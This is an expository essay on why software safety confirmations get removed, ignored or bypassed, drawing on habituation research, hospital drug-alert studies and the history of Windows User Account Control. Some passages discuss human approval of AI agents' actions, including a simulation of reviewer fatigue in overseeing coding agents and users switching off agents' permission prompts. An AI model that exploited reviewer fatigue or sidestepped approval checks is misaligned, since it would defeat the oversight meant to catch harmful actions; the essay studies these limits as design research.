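# How Product Friction Removes Safety Confirmations from Software, and What Makes Some of Them Last

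## What safety confirmations do and the ways they disappear

A safety confirmation is a step at which software stops a risky action until a person agrees to it. For example, when Mac owners first open a program downloaded from outside Apple's own store, the computer asks whether they are sure. According to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*, the question is there so that nobody misleads the owner into running software they did not expect, which makes it mainly a defence against attack. Other prompts exist to catch mistakes. When someone deleted a file, Windows used to ask whether they really wanted to move it to the Recycle Bin, the folder that holds deleted files until someone empties it. This could catch a deletion caused by a slip of the mouse.

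Confirmations have gained another use with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They let the user catch an action that an agent is about to take in the user's name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent always stop for approval before irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending an email or buying something, but generally not before reading a file or searching the web. Effects on other people, high cost and novelty are also reasons to ask.

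Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, defines a confirmation as a dialog box that appears as the direct result of a user's action, asks whether to proceed, and blocks further work until the user answers. A warning concerns a condition that might cause trouble later, such as the loss of data, money or privacy. Safety confirmations are both, because they involve risk. Microsoft discouraged other confirmations because a user who has just chosen a command obviously wants it to run, unless they made a mistake, so asking "are you sure?" adds little but an extra step. This objection is much weaker when an agent chose the action, because the user may be learning of it for the first time.

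Every prompt interrupts the person who sees it and takes some time and effort. Designers call this friction. A prompt's benefit depends on its detection rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. The reviewer is usually the user, but can be a second person or a program. The approval rate, the share of prompts that users accept, is much easier to measure but is a poor substitute for the detection rate. A false alarm is a prompt, warning or block that software raises for a safe action. Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it repeats.

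### Checks that a user can and cannot dismiss

Hospitals have terms for how hard a safety check is to override. Their drug-ordering software alerts doctors when two drugs interact badly. At Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a soft stop only issues an alert, while a hard stop blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the combination.

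A Mac has all of these degrees. For an app from a developer Apple has identified, the owner answers one question. For an app that Apple has not checked for malicious software, the owner has to try to open it, go into System Settings, find the Privacy & Security page, press Open Anyway and confirm once more. The Mac blocks known malware and moves it to the Bin, and the owner cannot override this.

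Web browsers have a hard stop too. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) lets a website instruct browsers to accept only secure connections to it, and one section is headed "No User Recourse". An early draft, W3C's *Strict Transport Security*, explains that users were clicking through security errors, and that the hard stop was meant to keep them from unintentionally lowering their own protection.

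A hard stop works even if the user isn't paying attention, but it depends on the software being right about what is harmful. That is probably why Apple blocks an app outright when it has found something wrong with it, but lets users override the block when it hasn't checked the app.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

For a prompt that the user can dismiss, the net value of each appearance is

V = q · d · L − c

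where q is the share of prompted actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate, L is the loss that a refusal avoids, and c is the cost of answering.

As an invented example, suppose that one prompted action in 2,000 is harmful, that each harmful action causes a $2,000 loss, and that answering the prompt takes ten seconds of a user's time, which costs $0.25 at $90 an hour. If users refuse one in ten harmful actions (d = 0.1), the prompt prevents an average of $0.10 in losses each time it appears, for a net loss of $0.15. If they refuse half (d = 0.5), it prevents $0.50, for a net gain of $0.25. The prompt breaks even at d = 0.25.

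The approval rate is nearly the same in both cases. If users never refuse a safe action, they accept 99.995% of prompts in the losing case and 99.975% in the winning one. Microsoft's guide offers a rule of thumb that designers should remove a confirmation if users give the same answer about 98 percent of the time, with a possible exception for security, legal and safety matters. The exception is necessary because, where harm is rare but serious, even a prompt that works perfectly gets a "yes" nearly every time.

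Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, asked readers whether they had ever clicked No with relief, and reported never having done it or seen it done. This is fair evidence about slips that are easy to repair, but hardly any evidence about rare, large losses, because in the winning case above a user would answer 4,000 prompts, on average, for each useful refusal.

The formula leaves out the safe actions that users wrongly refuse or that software wrongly blocks. Each one costs the value of the lost time or abandoned work, and safe actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a low rate of wrong refusals can cancel the benefit. In the example, refusing one safe action in a hundred, at $30 each, would turn the $0.25 gain into a small loss.

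Brian Strom and colleagues at Penn found in a randomised trial that a strong safety check can delay treatment patients need. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, makes bleeding much more likely. Nearly 2,000 clinicians got either a nearly hard stop on the combination or the hospital's existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. After 57.2% of alerts in the first group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the second. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, so the 57.2% includes orders that clinicians should have kept and does not measure how many errors the check caught. The university's review board had at first rejected the study because it thought the check would so obviously work that denying it to anyone would be unethical. The board ended the trial after six months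 because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

Answering a prompt also uses up attention, in addition to the ten seconds. *How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) described human attention as a shared, finite resource. People pay less heed to each successive warning, and the effect carries over to other warnings that resemble it. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* treats every unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, the economist's term for a harm that falls on someone other than whoever caused it. On this view, an unnecessary prompt in one program lowers d for the prompts in all the others, and the program's maker has little reason to prevent this.

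A designer can start improving V by raising d, and the obvious way to do that is to give the user a reason to refuse. Microsoft criticised one of its own security boxes in Internet Explorer because it advised users against opening a page but didn't explain the danger, which left them no basis for an answer. It also preferred the button label "Uninstall anyway" to "Uninstall", because the extra word suggests there is a reason to hesitate.

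Asking less often raises q if the designer drops the safe cases. If software in the example could recognise 1,500 of every 2,000 actions as certainly safe and let them through, one prompted action in 500 would be harmful, and the prompt would gain $0.15 each time even if users caught only a tenth of the harm. Felt and colleagues sorted 83 smartphone permissions by whether a user could easily reverse the action and whether abuse would be worse than an annoyance. They concluded that the phone could grant 55% of the permissions without asking. Another 23% could go through controls that are already part of the task, such as a photo chooser, where picking the photo counts as consent. Another 16% would need a dialog box while the app runs, and 6% would need a warning at installation. In the twenty most popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of 0.25 dialog boxes per app. The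 study left to later research whether users would read these fewer dialog boxes more carefully.

The photo chooser lowers c as well, since the user had to pick a photo anyway. The timing of a confirmation also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent on a long task should pause for confirmation, considering only the time that pauses take and save. Each pause takes the user a little while, but an error found only at the end takes longer, because the user must look back through the steps to find it, correct it, and have the agent redo what came after. In a trial with 48 participants, pauses placed by the model added prompts but cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. Pauses help only up to a point, though. A participant in the preliminary study said "I'd rather do it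 myself" about having to check every step.

Sometimes a prompt should be removed. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and each answer to the prompt costs $0.25, the prompt costs more than it saves whenever the loss from a harmful action is below $500, even if users catch every one. User complaints can help establish the cost of an answer. They are weak evidence of how often actions are harmful, how many of those users catch, and how large the losses would be, because people seldom notice a loss that a prompt spared them.

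### How a check ends

Removing the question from the product is only one of the ways in which a check can stop working:

- Deletion: Windows 8 no longer asks for confirmation when a user undoes the copying of a file, a change that Raymond Chen (2016), in *Why don't I get a file deletion confirmation warning from Explorer*, put down to "overwhelming customer feedback".
- A looser default (the default is the setting that applies to everyone who has not chosen another): new installations of Windows 8 moved files to the Recycle Bin without asking, as Softpedia's *Windows 8 Recycle Bin Warnings Off by Default for Deleted Files* reported.
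- Remembered consent: once a Mac owner has overridden the block on an unchecked app, the Mac stores the app as an exception and opens it normally from then on.
- A narrower trigger: Apple planned to ask Mac users every week whether an app could go on recording their screen, and changed that to every month after complaints, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia will now prompt you monthly (not weekly)*.
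- Bypass by users: hospital staff attach patients' barcodes to a computer cart, where they can scan them without going to the patient.
- Replacement by another safeguard: a program lets the user undo a deletion and stops asking about it beforehand.
- Survival in form only: a drug alert still fires, and doctors override it out of habit.

A single change can fall under several of these. In *Improving our file management basics*, a Microsoft post about the coming Windows 8, Simons listed the Recycle Bin question among the confirmations that the company had removed because users found them annoying or redundant. Softpedia quoted Jon Class, also of Microsoft, describing a milder change. The question was off only on fresh installations, upgraded machines kept their old setting, anyone could turn it back on, and Windows still asked before a permanent deletion. By this account, Microsoft had loosened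 a default, and the Recycle Bin itself had replaced the question as the safeguard.

Platt had singled out that question as the worst kind of confirmation, because fixing the few real slips is less trouble than interrupting everyone. Raskin argued for the general rule in his title, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Both arguments are persuasive where undo works, because undo brings L close to zero. Chen's case is the clearest example, since undoing a copy deletes a duplicate, leaves the original in place, and lets the user redo the copy. But this does not justify Platt's wider claim that confirmations should not exist anywhere. Undo cannot recover a payment that a thief has already spent or a password that a stranger has read, and Microsoft's guide adds that undo is not enough if users do not realise they have made a mistake. A replacement can also be weaker than what it replaces,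 as with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s that relied on software where earlier models had hardware safety locks.

Companies sometimes keep a confirmation despite complaints. Apple kept its monthly question about screen recording in the finished system, and the University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* stated that users could not grant access for more than a month at a time. Microsoft kept User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks users to approve changes to the system, but made it appear less often.

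Even when a maker leaves a check in place, users may bypass it. Hospital barcode systems require a nurse to scan both the drug and the patient's wristband, so that the right patient gets the right drug. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* recounts that Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround to these systems and 31 causes. Staff attached barcodes to carts and carried around prescanned drugs for several patients. The software then records a scan for every dose, though nobody has compared the drug with the person in the bed. Programmers bypass a check more openly when they switch off an AI coding agent's permission prompts, using a setting that the maker provides.

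It is harder than it seems to tell when a safety confirmation still appears but no longer works. Doctors override some kinds of drug alert more than 90% of the time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. But doctors are right to override false alarms, and the same paper cites research linking software that issues such alerts to reductions in medication errors of as much as 81% among hospital inpatients. An alert has failed when doctors dismiss true warnings along with false ones, and a count of overrides doesn't distinguish between the two.

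## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

People involuntarily start paying less attention to a warning the second time they see it. The usual explanation is Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory of habituation (1970). When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a memory of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares the warning with that memory. If the two match, the person responds from memory and looks at the warning less. If they differ, attention returns, which psychologists call sensitisation. The memory gets stronger with every repetition but fades while the warning is absent, so attention partly recovers after a break.

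Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have examined, including single-celled ones. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a way to save energy for what matters to survival. The paper concludes that people who tune out warnings are mostly not being careless, because the response is involuntary.

### Brain scans and an experimental app store

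Early studies inferred habituation from behaviour. In one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when its text then changed, only 14% noticed at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for the effect directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen to track brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling. It fell less for a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. The group then tested twelve such changes on 25 people for *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016). The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the box jiggle and making it zoom in.

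A single session cannot show whether people recover overnight or whether they also get used to warnings that vary. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people once a day for five days and tracked their eye movements. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others once in each of four variations. They also saw pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, so that the researchers could separate habituation from general tiredness.

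Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered between days, though by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly than attention to the fixed ones, but it did not recover any better overnight.

These participants viewed 260 images a day in a scanner, with nothing at stake. They might also have looked less at a warning because they recognised it and already knew the safe answer. The second experiment therefore measured what people did. The researchers built a working app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks, supposedly to study how people rank apps. Each download displayed a list of the permissions the app requested. Some lists included one of four permissions that the researchers had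 told students never to accept, such as deleting the owner's photos or charging purchases to the owner's credit card. Every student had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions, and the researchers had warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. At the start they refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. In the previous section's invented example, a perfect reviewer would save an average of $1 per prompt and each answer costs $0.25. A fall in the detection rate from 87% to 55% would cut the gain per prompt in that example from $0.62 to $0.30.

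Habituation may not explain the whole fall in refusals. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that neither group faced consequences, yet the group with changing warnings kept refusing far more often. That is good evidence that the warnings' appearance accounts for the 21-point gap. But refusals also fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing, and the lack of consequences could explain some of the fall in both groups.

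### Effort as a limited budget

People also skip security measures on purpose. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees mostly explained their choices by the drawbacks and benefits they expected from complying. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines, and that an organisation should treat this willingness as a budget and use it where it matters most. Seventeen interviews can show how employees explain their choices, but not how large the budget is or how much of it a single prompt uses.

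In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that users are often right to ignore security advice. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes each per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that every day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

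Herley did the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated American losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of the time, that justified less than three minutes of precautions per user each year, and banks usually refunded the victims anyway. His general test is that advice is worth following only if its cost is less than Δp · H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. This is the previous section's condition for a useful prompt, q · d · L > c, applied to a year instead of a single appearance of the prompt.

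His most striking example is the warning a browser shows when it cannot verify a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms, caused by things like expired certificates on honest sites. But he also observed that criminals avoided certificates because a bad one would trigger the warning. If so, the warning deterred some attacks, a benefit that a count of true and false alarms leaves out. Herley accepted that browsers could not simply do without certificates.

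Herley's argument is strongest when the person answering the prompt also bears the loss. An employee who approves a malicious program saves a few seconds, while the employer bears most of the damage, so ignoring the prompt can be rational for the employee but bad for the company. Herley's calculation also depends on knowing how often attacks succeed, and he wrote that nobody had that data for most attacks.

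Showing fewer prompts would help under both accounts, but the other remedies differ. If habituation is the problem, designers should vary a warning's appearance and leave longer gaps between showings. Neither change makes the warning more worth reading, so a user who has decided that the answer isn't worth the time will only find that a moving box takes longer to dismiss. If the economic account is right, designers should remove false alarms, make the answer quicker to give, or make sure that whoever answers has a stake in the outcome. These remedies have a weakness too, because people can habituate even to a warning that is always right.

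The app store experiment favours habituation, at least in part, because both groups had the same incentives and only the look of the warning differed. Evidence for the economic account is easier to find among people who see many alerts at work and can explain why they dismiss them.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Heleen van der Sijs led the project that introduced electronic drug ordering at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), she recalls that doctors complained to her in 2003 about too many useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. She and her colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, apart from those for serious overdoses. In one of the studies, the rate rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. Rates have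 stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

Some of this is plainly inattention. In a British survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them. But doctors also distinguish between alerts. At one hospital in the review, they overrode 93% of low-level interaction alerts and only 27% of high-level overdose alerts, which suggests they weren't dismissing everything out of habit.

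Many overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors had gone back over the records to judge the overrides. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts and ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Doctors most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. However, five of the studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found more harm.

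*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the clinicians most likely to be dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates from primary care practices in the United States and sampled eight overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The share of appropriate overrides does not show that the clinicians had read the alerts, because a doctor who overrides every alert unread will still be right two times in three if two-thirds of the alerts are irrelevant.

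If so many alerts are useless, the obvious remedy is to turn off the useless ones. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) investigated whether Erasmus MC could do this safely. Doctors there had overridden 1,963 interaction alerts in a month, and 24 kinds of alert accounted for 72% of those overrides. The researchers asked 18 physicians and 6 hospital pharmacists which of the 24 the hospital could turn off everywhere without endangering patients.

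Most of the 24 respondents wanted to turn some alerts off, but no more than 13 agreed on any one alert. They often said that an alert was well known, that it was not serious, or that they were already monitoring for the effect. A reason that holds for one doctor or ward may not hold for another, since departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients on particular drugs, and a surgeon may not know what a cardiologist knows well. The researchers considered several of the reasons questionable on safety grounds. They collected opinions and did not measure what would happen to patients with the alerts off.

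The disagreement suggests that a hospital would do better to send alerts to the people who need them than to delete them for everyone. Van der Sijs and colleagues proposed tying alerts to a doctor's specialty or knowledge, and showing them less intrusively while a patient's blood tests stayed within limits. Later, *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommended 14 ways of refining alerts and turning off only four alerts. Together, these changes would remove 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

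Erasmus MC also tried adding a level of seriousness to the text of each alert. According to the title of the thesis chapter on this change, the result was "better informed but increased overriding". Whether this was an improvement or a failure depends on whether the extra overrides were of minor or serious alerts.

### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate mixes together how often requests are harmful, how often the reviewer catches the harmful ones, and how often the reviewer refuses safe ones. With q and d as before, and f for the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses,

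approval rate = 1 − q · d − (1 − q) · f

In the previous section's example, where one request in 2,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything. Over 1,000 requests, that reviewer has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful request and therefore approving them all. So 1,000 approvals in a row are almost no evidence of inattention. A lower approval rate doesn't prove care either, since someone who refuses one request in a hundred at random will approve fewer than the perfect reviewer does. The same applies to browser warnings, for which researchers call the approval rate the click-through rate.

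To measure attention, a tester has to plant requests known to be harmful and count how many the reviewer refuses. The app store experiment did this, so its percentages can be read as detection rates. Planting also needs far fewer prompts. If 20 harmful requests are hidden among ordinary ones, a reviewer who detects 87% of harmful requests would refuse about 17 on average, and one who detects 55% would refuse 11. The software has to ensure that approving a planted request does nothing.

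Detection rates could be much lower in everyday use than in this test. In the app store, 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, and people who see a harmful request every third time are probably more watchful than people who see one in 2,000. The students also knew exactly which four permissions to look for, but people facing a real attacker would not.

### A simulation of a tired reviewer

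Approval fatigue means approving without reading after many requests. If it is strong enough, asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out for AI coding agents with a simulated reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, reliability (the chance of catching a dangerous action) falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 100% at 25 reviews, 50% at 50, and 20% from 65 onward.

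Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or as too dangerous to run. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send for review so that the least danger got through.

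| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything does worse than reviewing about two-thirds. The formula shows why. Suppose C is 25, the next action would be the reviewer's 50th, and ten of the 15 actions after it are dangerous. If the next action is dangerous, reviewing it gives a 50% chance of catching it. But reviewing it also pushes the 15 later actions one place down the queue, which lowers the chance of catching each of the ten dangerous ones by 2 percentage points. On average, the reviewer would miss 0.2 more of those ten, so the review is worthwhile only if the next action is more than 40% likely to be dangerous.

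The simulation had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and states that the result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that more review can be worse if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but it isn't evidence that they do, and 64% is not a suitable target for a real system. The share of actions that get through is high partly because the risk scores were poor on such hard cases. But the model is too optimistic about fresh reviewers. It assumes they never miss anything, whereas the students in the app store experiment missed 13% of forbidden apps at the start.

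Turan's labels are also open to dispute. Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A model playing three roles is a weak substitute for three people, but the doctors and pharmacists in Rotterdam disagreed in much the same way about which alerts they could do without.

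The app store results can be roughly compared with Turan's curve. Each student saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, and those with fixed warnings were still refusing 55% of the forbidden apps at the end. Turan's formula with C = 25 would have predicted 20%. But the students had nights and weekends to recover, while Turan's count of reviews never resets. Someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions in an afternoon may well tire faster than the students did. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers next.

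## Thinning prompts after complaints: Windows User Account Control

If people read prompts less carefully the more of them they see, a company might make its users safer by prompting them less often. Microsoft tried this with User Account Control (UAC), the Windows prompt that requests approval before a program changes the system. It introduced UAC with Windows Vista in 2007 and, after complaints, made the prompts rarer in Windows 7 in 2009. In 2024 it announced a replacement that will prompt users more often again.

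### What Vista's prompt was for

Most people used to run Windows with full administrator rights, so any program they opened could change anything on the computer. A virus could turn off the firewall without the owner noticing. Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that 75% of machines had only one account, with full rights.

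When an administrator signed in, Vista gave them two security tokens, which are records Windows checks to decide what a program may do. Programs normally ran with the token that carried only ordinary rights. When a program needed administrator rights, Windows stopped it and asked the user. If the user agreed, Windows used the administrator token for that task, which programmers call elevation. People with standard accounts, such as children and many office workers, had no administrator token, so someone had to enter an administrator's password.

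While the prompt was open, Windows dimmed the screen and switched to the "secure desktop", a separate display that ordinary programs cannot reach. Without it, malware could have imitated the prompt to trick the user into clicking Yes.

UAC was also meant to change how other companies wrote software. Because nearly everyone was an administrator, many companies had written programs that demanded administrator rights without needing them. Those programs failed on standard accounts, which employers and parents wanted to use, and they gave malware more to exploit. Under Vista, each of these programs set off a prompt, which its maker could remove by rewriting the program to run without those rights. Customers could see which program kept interrupting them, so unnecessary prompts became partly a problem for the company responsible.

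The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008, a drop of 78%. Fathi credited software makers with much of this drop, which is the best evidence that UAC achieved something even when nobody read the prompts. But some of the drop probably came from people installing less software. Fathi pointed out that people install a lot of software on a new computer and less as it ages. Microsoft counted installers as separate programs, so fewer installations would have lowered the total even if no company had rewritten its software.

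### Complaints and what the data showed

At least one Microsoft security engineer doubted the complaints at first. In *uac bs*, a Microsoft blog post from February 2007, the engineer recalled an acquaintance who claimed to see UAC prompts all the time. Pressed for an example, the acquaintance named logging on, but Windows never showed UAC prompts at that point. The engineer saw about two prompts a day and concluded that perception did not match reality.

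Data that volunteers' computers sent to Microsoft also supported the complaints. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session ran from logging on to logging off or lasted 24 hours. The figure fell to 33% with Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update, but users still objected. One complained to Microsoft about constantly having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Another found the prompts annoying but was glad that children now had to ask for the password before changing things.

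Microsoft's own Windows components caused about 40% of all UAC prompts. They accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista, and that number rose to 29 after the update because other companies had cut their prompts faster. Some prompts also duplicated each other. Someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer a UAC prompt right after the browser's own security warning.

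Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, although the approval rate alone cannot show this. They refused roughly one prompt in ten, probably far more than the share that came from malware, so most refusals probably blocked something harmless.

A laboratory study gave better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Microsoft then tested new designs that showed more clearly where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher. With these designs, 83% could explain the prompt.

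Rewriting the prompt produced this large improvement without reducing how often it appeared. But a person who can explain a prompt may still approve a harmful request. Fathi did not report whether Microsoft tested how many people would refuse one.

### Windows 7 asks less often

Vista had offered only two choices, all the prompts or none, and had made it hard to find the switch that turned them off. Windows 7 had four levels, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) set out for people testing the new system:

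- Always notify: Windows asks before every system-level change, as in Vista.
- Notify only when programs try to make changes: Windows does not ask when users change Windows settings themselves. This was the default.
- The same, without the secure desktop: the prompt appears on the ordinary screen, where malware can interfere with it more easily.
- Never notify: UAC is off.

To make the new default work, Microsoft stopped prompting users before granting administrator rights to selected Windows components. Programs from other companies still triggered the prompt.

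Microsoft also reduced prompts by changing tasks so that they no longer needed an administrator's approval. Someone with a standard account could now install updates from Microsoft, pair a Bluetooth device or reset the network adapter without a prompt. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* compares Windows 7 with the updated Vista, which helps to separate the two methods. Windows Update caused no prompts at any notification level, so Microsoft had removed the need to ask. Setting up backups caused no prompts under the default but as many as before under "Always notify", so the task still needed elevation and Windows 7 granted it without asking by default.

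A prompt becomes unnecessary when a program no longer does anything that requires approval. Silent elevation keeps the powerful operation but removes the user's chance to refuse it. Both changes reduce the number of prompts equally, so counting prompts doesn't reveal how much protection a company has given up. Silent elevation also let Microsoft avoid the pressure that UAC put on other companies to redesign their programs to get rid of a prompt, because Microsoft could put its own programs on a list of exceptions.

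There was still a reasonable case for the change. Some experienced users had turned off Vista's UAC, and one tester hoped the new default would be quiet enough to stop others from doing so. Suppose a tenth of users would turn off a strict prompt but everyone would keep a milder one. If all users face the same risk, the milder prompt prevents more harm as long as it is more than 90% as effective for each user. The case therefore depends on how many people would have turned UAC off and how much protection the silent elevations removed.

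### An experiment on the new default

Microsoft tested the default before choosing it. *Update on UAC* (2009) describes an experiment in which what its author, Jon DeVaan, called "regular people" used an early build of Windows 7. Half had the "Always notify" setting and half had the new default. People who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating and felt that they got in the way. This many prompts appeared in about 15% of sessions with "Always notify" and 4% with the new default.

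The new default therefore spared people irritation in about one session in nine. That is a real benefit, but about 85% of sessions stayed within the two-prompt limit even under the strictest setting. The engineer's 2007 estimate of two prompts a day was just within that limit.

Microsoft also compared how many people in each group got malware on their computers, and found no meaningful difference. It measured this by "defender cleaning", meaning infections that Windows Defender, its anti-malware program, had found and removed.

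This measure was poorly suited to detecting the harm from silent elevation. Both groups still saw a prompt before installing software from another company, and DeVaan considered that prompt the most useful part of UAC. A user tricked into installing malware would therefore have seen the same prompt in either group. The missing prompts mattered mainly afterwards, when malware already on the computer tried to gain administrator rights, and a count of infected computers doesn't show whether it succeeded.

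The count could also have missed the worst cases, because Defender can only remove malware it recognises, and malware with administrator rights may be able to disable Defender. If silent elevation had helped malware do so, some of the most badly damaged computers would have looked clean.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in infection rates. If malware reached 1% of computers in one group and 2% in the other, Microsoft would have needed about 2,300 computers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DeVaan did not report the group sizes or infection rates, but he promised to repeat the comparison in a much broader study during public testing.

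The measure was better suited to testing the hope that people who saw fewer prompts would read them more carefully. DeVaan wrote that UAC prompts become much less useful as their number grows, because people answer yes by reflex. If the change had worked as hoped, people who saw fewer prompts should have refused more malware at installation, leaving Defender less to clean up. Microsoft saw no such benefit, though a small experiment could have missed it.

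DeVaan also defended the default by arguing that the prompts did little against malware that was already running, because clever malware avoids anything that needs elevation. This may well have been true under Vista. But one reason for malware to avoid elevation is that the user would see a prompt, and that reason disappears if the malware can elevate silently. No experiment on an unreleased version of Windows could have measured how attackers would adapt, because they had little reason to write malware for it yet.

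According to Google Project Zero, Google's security research team, most ways of gaining administrator rights on Vista still showed the user a prompt. Windows 7 gave Microsoft's approved programs these rights without a prompt, and attackers could misuse some of those programs to gain the rights unseen. Malware has adapted and now regularly uses known ways around UAC. One public collection lists 81 of them. Microsoft has closed some, but others still work on current versions of Windows 11.

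This shows that the prompts Microsoft removed had been an obstacle to attackers, but not how much damage their removal caused. Not all of the 81 methods depend on silent elevation, and malware can steal a user's documents without administrator rights. Some users would also have approved the malware's request if prompted.

### The prompt that testers asked for

In early 2009, people testing Windows 7 noticed a flaw in the new default. Windows no longer asked users to confirm changes to its settings, including the UAC level, so a program that was already running could turn UAC off without the user seeing anything.

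In mid-January, a reader of Microsoft's post about the four levels asked how Windows would tell a person's clicks and keystrokes from those of a program. Two weeks later, Long Zheng, a tester who wrote the blog istartedsomething, published a demonstration of the flaw.

Microsoft refused to change anything, first in a prepared statement and then on its Windows 7 blog, as Paul Thurrott (2009) recounted in *Microsoft backtracks on Windows 7 UAC*. In the blog post, DeVaan argued that the flaw was not a vulnerability, because malware would first have to get onto the computer, and nobody had shown how it could do that without the user's consent. He added that UAC was not a "security boundary", Microsoft's term for a barrier it commits to defend by treating any way around it as a security bug to fix.

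Many of the testers who replied accepted the new default but wanted one extra prompt when anything tried to change the UAC level. One compared it to having a child's friend over. The friend could take a drink from the fridge without asking, but the tester would want to know if he started removing the lock from the bedroom door.

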